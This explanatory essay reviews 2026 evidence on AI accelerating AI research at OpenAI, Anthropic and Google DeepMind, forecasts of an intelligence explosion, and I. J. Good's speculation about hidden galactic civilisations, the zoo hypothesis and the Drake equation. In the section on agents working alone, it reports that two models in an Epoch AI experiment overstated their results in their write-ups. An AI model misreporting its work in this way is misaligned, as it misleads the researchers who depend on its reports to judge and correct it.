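Cunningham and colleagues called these results inconclusive in 2026 and had no better estimate. They suggested that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still.

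### Inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of daily work. By mid-August, the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the research staff. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

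How long an agent ran is a poor measure of what it achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever before, but they also had much more computing power, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

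Anthropic reported similar changes in *When AI builds itself*. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But it is easy to produce a lot of code, and nobody knows how much of this code was useful.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much AI contributes to Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic sorted that research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated each from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached this level on 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February. No work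 had reached level 5.

The rise probably looks more sudden than it was, because a task counts in full as soon as its rating moves from 3 to 4. Anthropic also used AI to rate AI's work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of any standard method. The weak-link argument is another reason for caution, because even if the 26% took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74%, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any greater speed-up would have to come from the tasks on which people and AI work together.

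The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had extensive access to the company's internal information. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

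This was more than many people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

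Anthropic's released models alone could reflect a single jump, when it introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise as fast as before. The acceleration looks steadier when its unreleased models are included. A single jump might come from one good idea, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each gain to help bring about the next. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips throughout. Even if AI were mostly responsible for doubling the speed of its progress, that progress could still slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

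Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists Google's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

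Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If research was getting harder, AI might have provided a large share of the work needed just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. But his remark deserves less weight than the October report, because only the report included measurements. Google DeepMind's experience also shows that a company can automate most of its programming without progressing noticeably faster.

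### Agents working alone

AI agents do very well at research tasks that a computer can score. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, traced METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. In 2022 the best models managed tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, in 2024 about 40 minutes, and by early 2026 about 12 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that on problems such as making a program run faster, recent models generally beat human experts given 8 to 40 hours, though the models often fail at complicated debugging.

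Two experiments in 2026 tested something closer to original research. In one, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such a method.

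*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents open questions instead of a target to beat. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was how to control the personalities that language models take on, and the other was how to detect that a table of data has changed too much for a model to be reliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, separate funds for experiments, and web access. For each question, a researcher who had worked on the original paper then marked the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

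The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for fixing one software fault, which the organisers had to do. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but gave up on them after small, inconclusive tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Other AI systems that they could ask to review their drafts found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach.

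In 1959 Good saw that a machine which improves itself must be able to recognise an improvement. If AI reviewers can do this for research, companies could use them to train better AI researchers. The reviews don't settle whether they can, because both papers were bad and the AI reviewers may simply have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues would need to show them some good papers to find out.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part, had already argued that AI's effects would be slow. But the scores were not close, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. A more serious limitation is that stronger models have appeared since, so a result about Claude Opus 4.8 may already be out of date.

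It is also unclear how much AI research depends on the judgement the agents lacked. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson thought, then agents that are good at measurable tasks could produce much of it. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that such gains may come in spurts, stalling whenever the parts of training that AI cannot improve become the bottleneck.

### Whether any system meets Good's definition

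AI's best results in 2026 were in mathematics. In November, Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In December, OpenAI used an internal model to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the main result has a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. In the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from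 1992 to 2025.

The best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve problems of this kind, so these systems have clearly done some intellectual work better than any person had. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and no known system does that.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This is a large improvement in about a year, but the model still failed to match the professional on more than half of the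 projects. Even a perfect score would not meet Good's standard, because the index only tests whether an agent's work is at least as good as an ordinary professional's.

The contrast probably has something to do with how easily the results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. A client's opinion of a design or a video is slower to obtain and harder to predict. AI research includes both kinds of work. A faster program is easy to recognise, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth following.

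An intelligence explosion could begin before any machine meets Good's definition. Eth and Davidson's argument requires only systems that can do all of AI research, and those systems might be poor at many kinds of freelance work. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "narrow acceleration" for the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere rises much more slowly. The Remote Labor Index could therefore be a late indicator of an explosion. Success at AI research would be an earlier indicator, and the unaided agents of 2026 had mostly failed at it.

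### Forecasts

In May 2026 Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

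Ege Erdil, who helped make the estimate from computer chess, was more doubtful. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. FutureSearch forecast a narrower event, giving a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027.

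These forecasts concern different events, so different measurements should change them. Clark's depends on AI doing every part of the work, and the most relevant figure is the share of research that Anthropic rates at level 5, which was zero in August 2026. If that share stayed at zero through 2027 while the share at level 4 kept rising, AI would be getting better at supervised research but no closer to doing research alone.

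Patel's forecast assumes that what happened in mathematics will happen in AI research, where results are harder to check. A larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment would test this. If experts still rejected the papers that the strongest models of 2027 produced, there would be much less reason to expect those models to match the best researchers soon after. If experts accepted papers on several unpublished questions, that would support Patel's forecast more than any number of further mathematical proofs.

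Evidence about what happens when computing power is held fixed should change Erdil's 20% the most. If companies ran the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues proposed and found σ clearly above 1, and efficiency also proved to be growing fast enough to put *r* above 1, an explosion soon after full automation would be much more likely. If σ turned out to be near zero, even Clark's forecast could come true without an explosion, because an AI system that trained its own successor would still have to wait for experiments to run. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to the median of 2040, which concerns work in general, and another year of gains like the last would make that date hard to defend.

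## Good's prediction that hidden civilisations would announce themselves

Good predicted disclosure late in *The Chief Entities*, and spent most of the essay explaining why there should be other civilisations at all. He admitted that his speculations had something of an "ancient ring", since people have filled the heavens with gods and angels for thousands of years, but said they rested on scientific reasoning. Parts of that reasoning were good science for their time, but others were guesses, some of which he stated with surprising confidence.

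### From planets to civilisations

Good first argued that planets are common. Some astronomers once thought that the Sun's planets formed when another star passed close by. Stars are so far apart that this would hardly ever happen, so planets would be very rare. By the time Good wrote, most astronomers thought that the Sun and its planets had condensed together from a rotating cloud of gas, which should happen often. Good also took the fact that about 80% of nearby stars belong to double or multiple systems as indirect evidence that single stars have planets. One star also seemed to wobble as though something dark were orbiting it. Astronomers later traced the most famous wobble of this kind, in Barnard's star, to the telescope, but Good was right that planets are common.

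He then argued that life would develop on many of these planets, because most biologists thought it very likely wherever conditions were right. This was a fair report of opinion. In 1966 Kubrick interviewed 21 scientists and other thinkers, including Good, for a prologue to *2001* that he later cut. According to Barnes's *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* (2005), they agreed there was probably intelligent life on other worlds. The website Scraps from the Loft reproduces some of the transcripts. In one, the Soviet biochemist A. I. Oparin calls the origin of life "an inevitable phenomenon". In another, the astronomer Harlow Shapley recalls that twenty-five years earlier he would have turned away any student who wanted to study the subject.

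But Oparin also said that we have only "a single copy of the Book of Life", the one on Earth. We can infer little from this one case about how often life begins, because we would be living on a planet with life even if such planets were extremely rare.

Good argued from life to civilisation using what he jokingly called the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics, the tendency of living things to become more complex. He expected a reasonable proportion of the planets with large life-forms to produce advanced civilisations. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, because evolution may well tend towards complexity without often leading to technology. Life on Earth remained microscopic for most of its history, and only one of its millions of species has ever built a radio.

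Nearly all the civilisations that did arise would be millions of years ahead of us, and Good thought most of them would have built ultraintelligent machines within about a century of the widespread use of electronics and lasers. A civilisation 100 million years ahead of us would have had such machines for about that long. Good thought the machines might have helped their makers to live almost for ever and to travel at close to the speed of light. The figure of a century is another guess, and a century has not yet passed since electronics and lasers came into widespread use on Earth.

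### How many would survive

Good expected most advanced civilisations to fail. Those without a planetary government would "of course" annihilate themselves, others would use up their planet's resources within a few centuries, and some would become redundant after inventing their machines. He guessed that at least 10% would reach planetary government, and that at least 10% of those would look far enough ahead to conserve their resources. The share that survives is then at least

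0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

He thought that our galaxy had probably produced thousands of millions of advanced civilisations, of which tens of millions would have survived. Even if there had been only 1,000, he wrote, probably at least one would have survived. His percentages imply about ten survivors. If the civilisations' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so "probably at least one" is very cautious. Perhaps he did not trust the percentages, since he put "say" in front of each and gave no evidence for either.

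The table shows how much depends on them.

| Advanced civilisations to begin with | Expected survivors if both shares are 10% | Expected survivors if both shares are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 million | 10 million | 100,000 |

Lowering both shares to 1% makes it about 90% likely that nobody survives if there were 1,000 civilisations at the start, but does not change the conclusion if there were 1,000 million. The starting number of civilisations therefore matters most, and it is also a guess. Of all these numbers, only the estimate of a billion or more planetary systems was based on any astronomy. If there were just a billion systems, most of them would have had to produce several civilisations each to reach Good's total.

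Good gave a much lower figure in a paper published the same year in Zetetic Scholar (1980), a journal about claims of the paranormal. He wrote of "millions of places where life has evolved", which is roughly a thousand times fewer than the total above and counts places with life of any kind. His argument still holds with this figure, because he needed only one civilisation to survive and spread. But it fails if the chance of life beginning at all is very small. If life starts on one suitable planet in a million million, we are probably alone in the galaxy, whatever share of civilisations survives.

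Good also thought the machines would help save their makers. He expected them to become an oracle whose advice even "the most stupid of politicians" would accept, which would lead to planetary governments. A civilisation would then only have to avoid destroying itself for the century or so between its first electronics and its first ultraintelligent machine. This makes the first 10% easier to believe if the machines give good advice, but by 1998 Good no longer expected ours to. He may also have been too strict in counting redundant civilisations as failures, since machines that outlast their builders could still settle the galaxy.

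### How the galaxy came to be at peace

Good wrote that a spaceship that ran out of fuel and drifted would take at least 10,000 years to reach the nearest star. He did not think this would stop beings who were almost immortal and could plan millions of years ahead. No individual would need to cross the galaxy, because settlers could stop at one star and their descendants could go on to the next.

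At a hundredth of the speed of light, a ship would take 1,000 years to travel ten light-years, Good's figure for the average distance between stars near us. If the settlers then waited another 1,000 years before sending out their own ships, crossing a galaxy 80,000 light-years wide would take 8,000 stages, or 16 million years. This is well within the 100 million years Good had in mind. The ships could carry whole villages, or frozen fertilised eggs and ultraintelligent machines to incubate them on arrival and educate the children.

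Settlers from different civilisations might have fought when they met. Good thought they would have resolved any such conflicts long ago and that a stable "United Worlds Organization" must exist. He called the fact that no extraterrestrials have annihilated us "strong evidence" for it.

As a Bayesian, Good should have been more careful. Our survival is strong evidence against hostile neighbours, but it is no evidence for peaceful neighbours over none. Suppose we start by thinking the galaxy is equally likely to be empty apart from us, full of peaceful civilisations, or full of hostile ones, and that hostile ones would have had a 1% chance of sparing us. Our survival then cuts the probability of a hostile galaxy from 33% to about 0.5%, and leaves the other two possibilities equally likely, at just under 50% each. Good could reply that his survival figures had already ruled out an empty galaxy,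 but those figures were guesses.

Earlier in the essay, Good had warned against this sort of mistake. Sherlock Holmes held that if only one hypothesis fits the facts, it must be true, however improbable it was at first. Good called this true but misleading, because if the only theory you can think of is very improbable, you have probably overlooked another.

Good expected the galaxy's rulers to belong to many species, since even the descendants of a single species would have diverged over hundreds of millions of years. From this he concluded "with reasonable confidence" that their organisation was sympathetic to all forms of life. He had first called them Top Beings, but changed the name to allow for machines and for part-living hybrids, which he called biomachines. He thought a biomachine would not care much about another's colour or shape and might be more sympathetic to other life than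 a purely biological creature would be.

Powerful species might get on well with one another and still treat weak ones badly. Good expected humans to behave no better. He wrote that if we found robots on the far side of the Moon and thought they endangered our plans to settle there, we would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few captive for research. He thought fear of retaliation would probably influence our conduct in space more than ethics would, until we reached "cosmic maturity". He assumed the Chief Entities had already reached it, and supposed they had probably evolved an instinct for peace as well as a police force.

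### Why they are silent, and why they would speak

Gerald Feinberg, a Columbia University physicist whom Kubrick also interviewed, says in the Scraps from the Loft transcript that it is a little surprising that we have seen no sign of superintelligent races, if there are any. He suggested that they might have come before there were people to notice. Humans in their present form have existed for only about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's history, so a single visit at a random time would almost certainly have missed us.

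Good could not use this explanation, because he supposed that the civilisations had settled the whole galaxy and stayed. He instead offered several reasons why they might keep quiet while they were here, drawing on the idea of a zoo, which Ball later made the subject of *The Zoo Hypothesis*. Good suggested that we might be good material for doctoral theses, in which case intervening would bias the statistics. The Chief Entities might also have learned from other young civilisations that an unmistakable announcement can destroy people's motivation to work and lead to chaos. Or they might be waiting for our ultraintelligent machines to take over, "especially if they themselves are machines!"

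These reasons fit the predicted date of contact in different ways. If research is the motive, something more urgent has to override it, because building the machine would not make us less interesting to study. The worry about our motivation to work would largely disappear, since Good had said in 1959 that people with such machines would no longer need to work. If the Chief Entities are waiting for the machines to take over, that comes some time after the machine is built.

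Good also suggested a more urgent reason for the Chief Entities to make contact. He wrote that soon after we build the machine, they "will be forced to announce their presence", because otherwise we might become obstreperous. He did not say what trouble he expected us to cause, though his remarks about robots on the Moon suggest an answer. On this account, our machine is a danger that they have to deal with quickly. If they are instead waiting for the machines to take over, ours would be the first thing on Earth worth talking to, and they might address it and ignore us. Good did not choose between these motives. He also did not ask whether a government worried about our machine would announce itself or do something less friendly, although he had mentioned that a "galactic police force" might prevent a civilisation from building one at all.

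The watchers would also have to be nearby to announce themselves "soon". If the nearest official authorised to speak to us were 1,000 light-years away, news of our machine would take 1,000 years to arrive, and the reply would take another 1,000. Good wrote that if we were left to ourselves for thousands of years, we might commit any number of crimes "in the name of high ideals and undefined abstractions". He therefore presumed that the galactic government was highly decentralised, with copies of a fixed constitution distributed widely. Local watchers could then presumably act without asking for instructions.

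Good had "little doubt" that hidden civilisations had observed us regularly since we began to use radio. By 1980 our earliest signals had travelled only about 80 light-years, so this claim too requires observers in our part of the galaxy. He suggested that some of their spacecraft might be very small and carry miniature ultraintelligent machines, which could land on the Earth and leave using little energy.

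Good expected the Chief Entities to make themselves known when they saw fit, and did not expect us to find them by looking. Astronomers had listened for radio signals at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, but he thought this more likely to detect ordinary advanced civilisations than the Chief Entities. So until somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, hearing nothing hardly counts against his theory. This protects the theory from refutation, but it also means that there was little evidence for it when he proposed it.

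### Telepathy and signals faster than light

Good ended the essay by discussing telepathy, which he raised because messages travel too slowly for a galactic government. Decentralisation was one solution, and signals faster than light would be another. He argued that Einstein's special theory of relativity does not strictly rule out such signals. It implies that if a signal travels faster than light for one observer, it travels backwards in time for some others. Evidence that people can foresee events would therefore be evidence that such signals exist. Good thought that if telepathy is possible, the Chief Entities must have perfected it by now. He guessed that the best life in the universe would then share a single consciousness, rather as the neurons in a brain do.

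He called the evidence for telepathy weak, and the paper in Zetetic Scholar shows how far his belief in it had fallen. In 1974 he had put the probability of experimentally testable telepathic foresight at about one in five. By 1980 he gave odds of 100 to 1 against any experimentally testable telepathy. His earlier view had depended partly on experiments by S. G. Soal in the 1930s and 1940s, and he now thought the evidence that Soal had cheated was overwhelming. He named the galactic mind "Godd" and wrote that it was unlikely to exist.

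Good still described Godd at length. He said the paranormal would be so important, if it existed, that even a small probability justified some speculation, and he compared this to Blaise Pascal's argument for religious faith. In 1965 he had valued the ultraintelligent machine in much the same way, by multiplying a small chance of success by an enormous benefit. This reasoning justifies thinking about an idea but gives us no more reason to believe it.

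Good's prediction that hidden civilisations would announce themselves does not depend on telepathy, because a decentralised government can communicate by radio. Good kept the old civilisations in his theory when he gave up Godd, and his summary in the same paper still says that ultraintelligent beings or their machines have had plenty of time to take over the galaxy. The summary does not mention the announcement, which suggests that he did not consider it the most important part of the theory.

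Good's tone makes it hard to judge how seriously he meant the rest. In *The Chief Entities* he remarked that Christ was somewhat more likely than Adam and Eve to have been a Top Being. But he first presented his ideas to a symposium organised by the Institute of Biology and the British Interplanetary Society, and he kept returning to them for sixteen years. He published the 1969 version in *Theoria to Theory*, a journal of "Science, Philosophy and Contemplative Religion". In Kubrick's interview he had suggested telepathy as a possible next stage of human evolution. Barnes reports that in 2005 he stood by what he had said in the interview, including a suggestion that computers might have personalities, and complained that his own computer told lies and behaved in a way we would call neurotic in a person.

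Good probably meant the argument from the age of other civilisations seriously and the details playfully. His prediction that these civilisations would announce themselves is somewhere between serious and playful, since he stated it without qualification but explained it in only one sentence.

### The galactic policeman

Peter Byrne's biography of the physicist Hugh Everett contains a more political reading. Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches into separate versions. He then worked on plans for nuclear war at a top-secret group that advised the American military chiefs, as the Federation of American Scientists (2010) recounts. Good was interested in both parts of this career. He wrote in Zetetic Scholar that he had proposed a branching universe at an Oxford conference in 1954, three years before Everett published.

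Byrne reports in an endnote that Everett and Good knew each other. Both did work in Princeton for the communications division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, probably on codes for the National Security Agency. Everett's papers include a copy of Good's 1964 essay "The human preserve". In Byrne's description of the essay, telepathic Chief Entities secretly govern the galaxy and keep order in what amounts to a zoo. Without them, self-replicating intelligent machines would have taken it over long ago. Byrne says Good meant this as an analogy with the American security state, which presented itself as a global policeman.

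If the description is accurate, the 1964 essay already had the zoo and the name "Chief Entities". It also gave the watchers a different job from the one in the 1980 text, where they protect the galaxy from people like us and may be machines themselves. Byrne mentions no announcement, so the endnote does not help date that prediction.

The Cold War influenced the essay. Good assumed that a civilisation without a planetary government would destroy itself, and he blamed politicians' unconscious "lust for power" for the crimes he expected us to commit. But the 1980 text does not point to America in particular. The name "United Worlds Organization" recalls the United Nations, which Good had wanted in 1962 to control the first ultraintelligent machine. His galactic government has a constitution and many member species, and no single power does the policing. Byrne may have had other evidence of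 what Good intended in 1964, but the endnote gives none.

The essayist Gwern Branwen looked into the essay after reading the endnote, and judged it a historical piece of minimal general interest. Branwen found Good's case for many civilisations cogent enough for its time, and noted that Good had been right about planets, but based the verdict on the objections that parapsychology has failed and that we can now be fairly sure there are no intelligent aliens. The failure of parapsychology does little to weaken Good's argument, which works without it. But if Branwen is right about the aliens, the prediction fails even if we build an ultraintelligent machine.

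## Whether anyone could be watching unseen

Good's prediction can be right only if watchers exist, are close enough to act soon after we build the machine, and can stay hidden until then. Nobody has found a sign of them, as Good would have expected. But we would also find none if the galaxy were empty, and that explanation doesn't assume anyone is hiding.

### The case for hidden watchers

The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky believed that life fills the cosmos, and in 1933 he asked why none of it had visited us or sent a sign. According to *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* (Finney, Lytkin and Finney, 2000), he proposed that beings far more intelligent than us were deliberately holding back because they hoped humanity would produce "a new and wonderful stream of life" to supplement their own. This also explained why they had not raised us to their level, since we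 would then have had less to add.

Ball thought that life emerges wherever conditions are right and that the universe has many such places, so other civilisations should exist. Universe Today quotes his conclusion that we can understand their failure to interact with us only by supposing that they avoid it on purpose. He admitted in *The Zoo Hypothesis* that we will never find them if they do not want us to and have the technology to prevent it. He therefore called the hypothesis "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations", in a passage that IFLScience reproduces. Finding a civilisation that was trying to hide would refute it, but further silence would be equally consistent with a zoo and an empty galaxy.

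Twelve years later, Ball (1985) returned to the question in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* and listed ten possible answers, from "there are no others" to a supernatural god. Most of his colleagues in radio astronomy assumed that other civilisations were at or below our level, or wanted to talk but could not attract our attention. He thought this vastly underestimated them. He reasoned that we will start cataloguing the galaxy's living planets as soon as we can, so an older civilisation should have done it long ago. If it had wanted to announce itself, we would know, so it must be either ignoring us or studying us discreetly. Ball thought it likely that we are being ignored, and that this answer was unpopular because people like to feel important.

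Ball took his reason for discretion from Kuiper and Morris, who had argued in 1977 that full contact with a superior civilisation would abort our own development. Our teachers would already know almost everything we might discover, and Ball did not want to be a perpetual pupil. We might prefer to be left alone for this reason, but it may not persuade the watchers.

The most recent case for taking the zoo hypothesis seriously also works by elimination. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, conclude that other technological civilisations are extremely rare, absent or deliberately hiding. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) goes through their reasons for rejecting other explanations. Travel between stars is slow but physically possible. Self-destruction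 would have to happen to every civilisation, because a single survivor could have spread. Every civilisation would also have to prefer staying at home, and alien motives presumably vary. If one civilisation in a hundred would spread, there is about a 90% chance that ten civilisations would all stay at home, but almost no chance that a thousand would.

The two remaining answers are not equally good. An empty galaxy requires only that some step on the way to technology is very rare, while a zoo requires many civilisations and something that keeps all of them quiet. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch argue against the stay-at-home theory on the grounds that civilisations would have varied motives. That variety also counts against all of them keeping a secret, unless somebody enforces it.

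### The missing colonists

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart gave the name Fact A to the claim that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He thought this was the most important evidence, and that scientists had overlooked it because it was so familiar.

Like Good, he pictured settlers moving from star to star, but at a tenth of the speed of light. If nobody paused between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Fuel was no great obstacle, since he calculated that a fusion-powered ship would need about nine times its own weight in hydrogen to speed up and slow down. So anyone who set out more than two million years ago has had time to reach us. The galaxy is about 5,000 times as old as that, so it would be a remarkable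 coincidence if the first travellers had left only in the last two million years.

Hart treated the zoo hypothesis as one of many explanations that depend on what aliens choose to do. He objected that such an explanation works only if it holds for every civilisation at every time. Even if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega were too absorbed in spiritual contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the peoples of Procyon, Sirius and Altair.

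That is a strong objection to the idea that everyone happens to stay at home. It is weaker against Good's view, because a rule enforced by a police force doesn't need everyone's agreement. Good could also have questioned Fact A. In his account the watchers are already nearby, some perhaps in very small craft, and we observe only that nobody has settled here openly.

The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing the colonists with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. In the biologist Leonard Ornstein's summary (1982, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*), machines avoid the cost and fragility of living crews, and if anyone had launched them, the galaxy would now contain so many that we would have noticed. The sender pays only for the first probe. If each probe makes two more and then stops, the 37th generation has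 over 130 billion members, enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Tipler estimated that exploring or colonising the galaxy would take less than 300 million years with rockets like ours. He thought it would cost less than running a powerful radio beacon for a few centuries.

Tipler's probes needed roughly human intelligence, which he expected machines to reach within a century. He and Good therefore drew opposite conclusions about the galaxy from similar assumptions about machines. Good seems to have thought of such machines first, since Byrne's description of the 1964 essay says that the Chief Entities restrain them. The astronomer Carl Sagan later gave Tipler much the same answer, that an advanced civilisation would stop such machines from spreading. Tipler replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that humans are intelligent machines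 made of organic molecules, so an intelligent machine made of metal would also be a person. If so, Sagan's ban amounts to forbidding people to have children, which would be hard to justify and harder to enforce forever. According to *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022), neither side clearly won.

Tipler's argument depends on there being too many probes for us to miss. That makes it good evidence that nobody has released machines that multiply without limit, since those would have used up the asteroids, but poor evidence that nobody has sent quiet ones. A few dozen small probes that stopped copying themselves on arrival could be drifting among the asteroids today without any astronomer having noticed.

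### Visitors before there was anyone to hide from

In *Why SETI Will Fail*, about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the astronomer Ben Zuckerman (2019) considers when visitors would have arrived. He points out that oxygen built up in the Earth's atmosphere about two billion years ago, and that a good enough space telescope can detect it from far away. Since then, anyone within a few hundred light-years could have seen that the Earth had life, and millions of Sun-like stars have drifted through that region. A civilisation on a planet around one of those stars could not have learned about the Earth's forests or dinosaurs by radio, so it would have had to send a ship. Even a voyage of 1,000 years is short compared with waiting a billion years or more for somebody here to build a transmitter.

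This also answers an argument by Sagan and William Newman, who thought that a civilisation 200 light-years away would have to settle some 200,000 planetary systems before it happened to reach ours. Zuckerman replies that a civilisation with telescopes would know which systems were worth visiting.

Zuckerman also expects visitors to stay, like the Polynesians who reached Hawaii. For nearly all of those two billion years, only microbes and animals lived here, so settlers would have had nobody to hide from. The lack of any settlement therefore suggests to him that very few civilisations, if any, existed around all those stars.

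The astronomer Amri Wandel tries to rescue the zoo hypothesis by suggesting that other civilisations may care only about technological societies, in which case they would have to hide for only a few centuries or millennia. Concealment matters only once there are people with telescopes, but the ban on settling Earth must have held from the start, because otherwise the settlers' descendants would be living here instead of us. Wandel's suggestion doesn't shorten that ban.

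Good's watchers could have done both if they valued living planets from the beginning, and he did suppose that they were sympathetic to all forms of life. An expedition that visited briefly a billion years ago would have left few traces, because the Earth's surface has been remade since. But his theory then requires the watchers to have had a conservation policy before the first animals existed.

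### Putting uncertainty into the Drake equation

Good's estimate that tens of millions of civilisations had survived came from multiplying single guesses together. Astronomers often do the same with the Drake equation, which gives the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Here *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f_p* is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n_e* is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

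Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from putting a single number in each place, as if we knew it. They illustrate this with an imaginary equation in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Suppose that all we know about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value, the product is

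0.1⁹ = one in a billion.

A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases. A few small factors are enough to make the product tiny, and we miss that possibility if we use only the middle values. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the crowded galaxies offset the empty ones.

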